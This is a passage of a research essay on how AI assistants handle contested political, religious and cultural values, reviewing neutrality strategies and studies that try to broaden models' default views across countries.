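Fisher and colleagues list eight ways to approximate political neutrality. In a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering, present all reasonable views, or give a view and label its bias. A whole system can treat all users alike, mirror each user's leanings, or come with a published account of its own leanings. The eighth way is to have many models with different biases. The right choice depends on the question. In their example of a decision process, the model should simply answer questions about universal rights, which need no approximation, and present several views on most questions of political opinion.

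The survey question could fall under either heading, depending on whether the developer regards it as contested. Models already differ on such cases. Fisher and colleagues tested four models on statements based on the Universal Declaration. GPT-4o responded directly to 64.6% of the statements, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8% and avoided another 16.7%. These figures are rough, since GPT-4o labelled the answers and agreement was only 75% when two people checked a small sample. Still, it is striking that a model would present several sides on rights that most governments have endorsed.

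| Approach | Response to "Is homosexuality justifiable?" | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow default | One view, such as Claude's 10 out of 10 | Whose view to adopt |
| Human rights as a shared limit | No help with persecution, but no full moral verdict | Which rights to include |
| Overton pluralism | The main views, with reasons | Which views are reasonable |
| Steerable pluralism | The view of a tradition that the user names | Which traditions to allow |
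| Distributional pluralism | Mostly 1 for one country, mostly high scores for another | Which population to match |
| Bounded personalisation | A view close to the user's own | Who sets the bounds |
| Refusal | No view | Which questions to refuse |
| Labelled bias | One view and a description of its slant | Who measures the slant |

All eight approaches depend on somebody's value judgement, but some of those judgements give the developer much more power over the user than others do. A company that decides which views are reasonable still leaves the user several to choose from.

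### Disputes of fact and disputes of value

Presenting a range of views is not good in itself when a question has a right answer. If a user asks whether human activity is causing climate change, a model that gives both sides equal space misleads them, even if its answer looks fair. Fisher et al. and Sorensen et al. both warn against this false balance.

Sorensen and colleagues try to separate the two kinds of question by distinguishing "correct" answers from "reasonable" ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Both definitions mix evidence with popularity. Large numbers of people reject human evolution, so creationism would count as reasonable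 under the second. Sorensen and colleagues intend the range of reasonable answers for questions without an established correct one, which mostly avoids this result. It would be cleaner to judge factual claims by evidence alone and to consider how many people hold a view only when the dispute is about values.

Many questions involve both facts and values. Whether a carbon tax would reduce emissions is a question for economists, and a model should report the evidence even if one party dislikes it. How much people today should give up for people in 2100 is a question of value, so a range of views is appropriate. A model misleads users if it treats the value question as settled or the evidence on emissions as a matter of opinion.

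The correct answer to some factual questions also depends on where the user is. An American emergency number is wrong for a user in France. An AI system can correct this by finding out the user's location and giving the local number, which doesn't require it to represent French values.

### How far each argument reaches

The argument from predictability supports any stable default, so it gives no reason to prefer secular answers to religious ones. A company could test a model equally thoroughly whether it always set out the main views or always took a side. It could even test a model that adapts to users, by having testers pose as different people.

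The numerical argument for defaulting to the majority's answer favours whichever answer most users want, and on religion that may not be the answer models give now. American adults expected more religious content than models gave them, and much of the world is more religious than the United States.

Human rights justify a small set of shared limits. They are a good reason for a model to refuse to excuse wife-beating anywhere, but they don't determine whether its reply to a grieving user should mention God, or whether its career advice should put the family first. The more values a developer treats as non-negotiable, the more the list will resemble the outlook of one culture. Gabriel adds that people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal and people today may be making similar mistakes, which is a reason to keep even widely shared principles open to revision.

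The argument about flattery also counts against narrow defaults. A secular progressive who talks every day to a secular progressive model hears little disagreement, even if the model never adapts to its users. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that pluralism across a population is not enough if it fails in individual conversations. A model that agreed with devout users about God and with atheists about God would look balanced in a survey of its answers, but each user would hear only one side. A model that brought up other views with everyone would address the worry that people never encounter them.

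Only the argument about serving a particular public supports defaulting to one culture's views. It requires the developer to say whom the model is for, and people outside that public to have an alternative. A company that sells a general assistant worldwide can't rely on this argument unless it is willing to describe its product as, say, a secular American assistant.

The objections to narrow defaults have limits too. The complaint that people had no say is about how a default is chosen, so it applies to a broad default that a company imposes but not to a narrow one that users vote for. Disclosure would only partly answer the complaint about false neutrality. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias. The objection from scale would weaken if users could choose among models with truly different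 outlooks.

None of the general arguments shows that the present default is the right one for a worldwide assistant. Its defenders can still argue for its values directly. The best defence of Claude's 10 is that there is nothing wrong with homosexuality, and many people find that convincing. But that argument is only about homosexuality, so it doesn't justify individualist advice about an arranged marriage or leaving faith out of a reply to someone who is grieving.

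## What has been shown to widen a model's view

A developer who wants to broaden a model's default view can change the training data, the annotators, the training method, the way people use the model, or the rules behind it. Researchers have tested changes to most of these. Most tests used small research models, and most measured how well a model matches a named country or group, which is easier to score than whether its default view has become broader.

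### Recruiting more kinds of annotators

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something on which people around them would disagree. Participants rated opening replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each rating is linked to the participant's anonymised profile, so researchers can separate Mexican ratings from Canadian ones, for example.

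PRISM is also skewed. Its participants all spoke English and came from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Samples matched to the census were available only for the United States and the United Kingdom, at a minimum of 300 people each, so these two countries supplied about 40% of the participants. The researchers acknowledge that the full sample still leans White, Western and educated.

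A bigger problem is the lack of variety in models' replies. Zhang and colleagues found that the English replies of 21 models covered only 41% of the preferences in their five-country survey. When they tried to teach models traditional, secular, survival or self-expression values using PRISM's prompts and original replies, four standard methods, including supervised fine-tuning and DPO, all struggled because the replies were too alike.

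The remedy was to ask one model for four replies that represent diverse values, the same instruction that had raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%. If a model gives a traditional reply 4% of the time, four separate samples will include at least one about 15% of the time ($1 - 0.96^4$), and reaching 60% would take about 23. The more varied replies substantially improved all four training methods, and one model prompted this way gave better training data than 21 models sampled separately.

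Zhang and colleagues used the technique to build Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of replies, and annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing. The collection covers no African country, and annotators can still choose only from what a model produces as "diverse values". The training gains were also for models that the researchers tuned themselves, not for a commercial assistant. Even so, this is probably the most useful finding about annotation, because a developer can apply the fix by adding one sentence to a prompt.

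### Building models for a region

Another approach is to build a separate model for the people whom general models serve badly, but the results so far are disappointing. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) found that PatagonIA, a Latin American model, did no better on questions about Latin American culture than medium-sized general models such as GPT-4.1-mini.

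*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared three regional models with four general ones on questions from the World Values Survey. The researchers asked each model, in the local language, how someone from a given country would answer. The score measures how much closer these responses were to the country's real answers than the model's own answers to the plain question in English. The maximum score is 1, and a negative score means that the responses were further away.

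| Language and countries | Regional model | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, India | Airavata, 0.031 | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.032 | 0.042 |
| Russian, Russia | YandexGPT, 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.064 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| Arabic, three countries | Jais, −0.022 | 0.114 | 0.121 | 0.036 | 0.088 |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the regional models, because a model whose default is already close to local opinion has less room to improve. The versions of Jais and YandexGPT were also small, with eight billion parameters, while some of the models they were compared with were among the largest available. A regional model may still be worth building for its command of the language, low cost or independence from foreign companies, but it won't necessarily reflect local opinion.

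Multilingual training data can also improve a model's knowledge of some regions and worsen its knowledge of others. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) fine-tuned the multilingual model Tiny Aya on cultural data and tested its knowledge of social norms. Versions tuned with English data and with multilingual data both scored 0.761 overall. The multilingual version did better on the Americas (0.765 against 0.708) and Africa (0.766 against 0.739), but worse on West Asia (0.693 against 0.719). Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

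### Training a reward model for one country

A developer could instead keep one general model and train a different reward model for each country. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, did this for seven countries, using the PRISM ratings. The method has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of replies that participants from one country rated, and note which reply each participant preferred.
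2. Score both replies with an existing general reward model. In the basic version, drop every pair on which it agrees with the participant.
3. Give each remaining pair a weight, which is lower the more strongly the general model disagrees with the participant.
4. Train a copy of the general reward model on the weighted pairs.

If $y_+$ is the reply that the participant preferred, $y_-$ is the other reply and $r$ is the general model's score, the weight is

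$$W = \min\left(1,\; e^{(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-))/\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a setting close to 1. Suppose the general model gives the secular reply to a grieving user a 70% chance of winning, and a Mexican participant prefers the religious one. With $\beta = 1$, the pair gets a weight of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If the general model were 90% sure of the secular reply, the weight would fall to 0.11. Training therefore learns least from the pairs on which a country differs most from the mainstream.

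Oh and colleagues chose this because a large disagreement may come from a careless label or an extreme opinion. The table shows the downside of this choice in the accuracy of one small reward model, averaged over the seven countries.

| Training | All pairs | Pairs on which participants disagreed with the general model |
|---|---|---|
| None (the general model) | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the country's ratings | 62.1% | 27.4% |
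| Dropping agreed pairs, without weights | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Dropping agreed pairs, with weights, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The full method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.3 points on average, using roughly 60% of the data. But on the pairs where a country's participants differed from the general model, its choice still matched the general model's 71% of the time. With a larger reward model, the best version of the method beat ordinary fine-tuning by less than 0.2 points.

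The results were better on survey questions, where similarity to national opinion rose from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100 across Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada, although Australia's score fell slightly. The researchers tested only countries where the method had already done well, and they did not use the reward models to train an assistant. The case of Starling showed that a reward model's preferences don't always carry over to the assistant.

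### Fine-tuning on the groups a model matches worst

Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned each model on survey data from the five groups whose answers it reproduced worst. To find those groups, they described 63 kinds of people by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education, asked the model 100 times how important God would be to each, from 1 to 10, and compared its answers with the survey's. They then trained the model on the five groups' most common answers to survey questions unrelated to religion, and asked about God again.

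The five groups for Bielik, a Polish model, were all American. Training took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor and reduced the average gap by 16.8%, from 0.34 to 0.28 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The improvement on a question outside the training data is encouraging.

However, the gap for Chinese groups grew by an average of 50%, and the five worst-matched groups after training were all older Chinese people. Bielik seems to have learned to give higher numbers for every group. This moved its answers closer to those of the Americans, who average 6.7, and incidentally the Slovaks, who average 6.4, but further from those of the Chinese, who average 2.8. Averaged over all 58 groups that were not targets, the change was too small to be statistically significant, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the wider gap for Chinese groups.

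The method failed with Qwen3, a smaller Chinese model. The five groups used were all Chinese, and the model's answers for four of them ended up further from the survey than before. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect the model was too small, but the two models also differed in their earlier training and in how far their answers were from the survey at the start. The study covers one question and three countries, so the figures may not generalise. But the side effect probably matters more widely, since moving all of a model's answers in one direction is easier than teaching it to tell groups apart.

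### Matching cultures and losing variety

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, looked for the same kind of loss in six open models with four to nine billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, then had them answer 31 questions as particular respondents, each described by country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status.

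The alignment score measures how close a model's answer is to the real respondent's. The diversity score measures how much the model's answers differ between people from different countries. Both run from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by up to 11.9 points. But it also lowered every model's diversity score, from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11, while the real respondents scored 37.9. The tuned models used only one or two different options per question, compared with 3.6 for the respondents.

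On one question, 54% of people said they trusted people of another nationality somewhat. Nearly all the tuned models answered "Do not trust very much" for everybody. That answer was next to the most common one on the scale, so it was rarely far off.

The study's alignment score rewards such behaviour. In the earlier example, the population's answers split 40/30/20/10 across four options. Suppose a model knows this split but nothing that distinguishes one person from another. If it always gives the second option, it is on average 0.8 steps from a randomly chosen person and scores 73. If it varies its answers in exactly the population's proportions, it reproduces the real variety but is on average 1.08 steps away and scores only 64.

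The trade-off may therefore be less fundamental than *Aligned but Flattened* suggests. The paper proposes that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a small part of the network, and finds that tuned models activate largely different and often fewer neurons, but it does not claim to have proved the cause. The researchers also had the models always pick the most likely answer, which hides any variety in the underlying probabilities. Repeating the test with sampled answers would take fairly little work. Until someone does, developers should check variety separately, because alignment scores alone can't show whether a model understands 14 countries or gives the same safe answer for all of them.

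The diversity score also compares people in different countries, so it doesn't measure whether a model preserves disagreement within Nigeria or China. The paper reports on one poorly matched Nigerian group. After tuning on data that left out the United States and Australia, all six models matched this group worse than before. With the full data, three of the six matched it better.

### Naming the country in a prompt

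Users can try to widen a model's view by telling it where they are from. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele, Tao and colleagues found that asking later GPT models to answer as someone from a given country improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries. Wedgwood and colleagues tested whether the wording of the prompt matters. They put 101 questions to four models in 13 combinations of language and country, with four kinds of prompt, and collected 21,008 responses.

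Translating the question by itself hardly helped, and on average it moved three of the four models slightly further from local opinion. The table shows how much of the original gap closed when the prompt also named a country. Its figures are calculated from the study's averages.

| Model | "I am from Egypt" | "Answer as if you are from Egypt" | "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" |
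|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3 | −2% | 6% | 11% |

The percentages somewhat understate the improvement, because the study compares a single answer with a whole population's answers, and no single answer can match people who disagree. In the 40/30/20/10 example, even the best answer leaves a gap of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's average gap after the prediction prompt was also 0.27.

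Prompts that named a country worked best where national differences are large and well known. The prediction prompt brought GPT-5.4 much closer to local opinion on religion and science, but made little difference for Britain, Canada and the United States. It also led GPT-5.4 to overestimate how much Indians trust institutions and underestimate how much Chinese respondents said they trusted them. Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts, and many of its refusals were in Arabic.

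These are commercial models, so this is direct evidence that users can change a released product's answers. But the prompt that worked best was a request for a prediction about other people. "I am from Egypt" is closer to what a user might write, and it had much less effect on most of the models. Users who don't mention a country still get the default answers.

### Averaging several personas

A single persona can easily become a caricature. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used four for each country: a young, a middle-aged and an older person, plus a national average, all based on World Values Survey data. Their method, DISCA, measures how strongly the model favours each option under each persona, then moves the answer towards the personas' average without changing the model's weights.

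The theory behind it is that disagreement among personas makes their average less trustworthy. If $N$ personas scatter around the country's true preference with variance $\tau^2$, and that preference is a distance $\Delta$ from the model's default, then the best fraction of the average correction to apply is

$$\gamma^* = \frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2 + \tau^2/N}$$

With four personas and $\Delta = 1$, the fraction is 0.8 when the variance is 1 and 0.5 when it is 4. Nobody knows $\Delta$ in practice, so DISCA applies the idea only loosely. It searches for a small adjustment beyond the average and shrinks that adjustment when two separate searches disagree.

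The main test used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, with human answers from 20 countries. DISCA brought all seven open models closer to national preferences, six of them by 10% to 24% and the smallest model by 3%. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, DISCA reduced the distance from those preferences from 0.454 to 0.346. Describing the country's values in a paragraph reduced it only to 0.452, and prompting the model to answer as several personas reduced it to 0.364.

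Dao-Sy and colleagues then tested the parts of their method separately. Removing the adjustment based on disagreement made the results very slightly better on average. Most of the gain came from the personas' average and from pulling each answer towards the method's earlier answers for the same country. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the wrong country's profile raised the distance by at most 0.003, whereas the whole method had lowered it by about 0.07 or more. Less extreme answers score better on this measure, so some of the improvement probably has little to do with any country's values.

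The personas did help in a task closer to ordinary use. The researchers had the same Qwen model write several short passages in response to prompts that didn't name a country, then used the personas to select one. The number of references typical of the target country rose from 8 to 47 across 288 prompts, and a plain average of the personas did about as well, with 49. This method requires running the model several times for each answer. The software also needs a score for every option, which commercial chatbots often don't provide.

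### Consulting the public

A company can bring outside views into its rules without changing whom it hires. In 2023, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic turned the popular ones into a constitution and trained a model on it. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele's summary of the published results, the model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, and its score on a general knowledge test stayed within 0.1%. This is better evidence than most consultations produce, because it includes measurements of a model trained on the public's answers. But the model was experimental, the participants were all from one country, and a test of social stereotypes doesn't show whether a model's answers on religion or family became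 broader.

OpenAI used a public consultation to revise the rules for products that people use. After pilot studies with about 1,000 people, it surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that they largely agreed with the document and that OpenAI adopted changes based on the disagreements. These changes could affect ChatGPT's answers, because *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a shared framework for training and evaluation. OpenAI reported early in 2025 that its models followed the document significantly better than its best system of the previous May, but that improvement covers the whole document and doesn't show that any change from the consultation affected the models' answers. OpenAI could test this by putting the disputed questions to its models before and after each revision.

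A sample of a thousand people is enough for a decent estimate of majority opinion, but not of small groups' opinions. A religious minority that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten members in it. The company also chooses the questions and decides which disagreements to act on.

### Documentation and the EU's rules on data

Documentation lets other people see a skew and correct it, though it doesn't change a model by itself. In 2018 Batya Friedman, who had worked on the 1996 classification of bias, and Emily Bender proposed "data statements" that describe whose language a dataset contains and who labelled it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed similar "datasheets" the same year. PRISM comes with a data statement, and its detailed profiles allowed Oh and colleagues to train a reward model for each country. Nobody could complete such a form for a corpus of billions of web pages,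 because nobody knows who wrote most of the text.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the web domains that supplied the most text. The summary would show, for example, how heavily a corpus relies on British and American news sites, but the Act doesn't require the company to change the mixture.

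Article 10 of the Act goes further and regulates the data itself. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and statistically suited to the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must also consider where and in what setting the system is meant to be used, and look for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination. They therefore have to specify the population their data should represent, which most claims about representative data leave vague.

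The duty covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, education or credit. A general chatbot doesn't fall under Article 10 merely because many people ask it about marriage or God. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even on the original schedule, the duty would have applied for only four months by December 2026. It also regulates a system's data rather than its answers, so a hiring tool could comply and still favour one culture's idea of a good employee if its reward model or written rules contained that bias.
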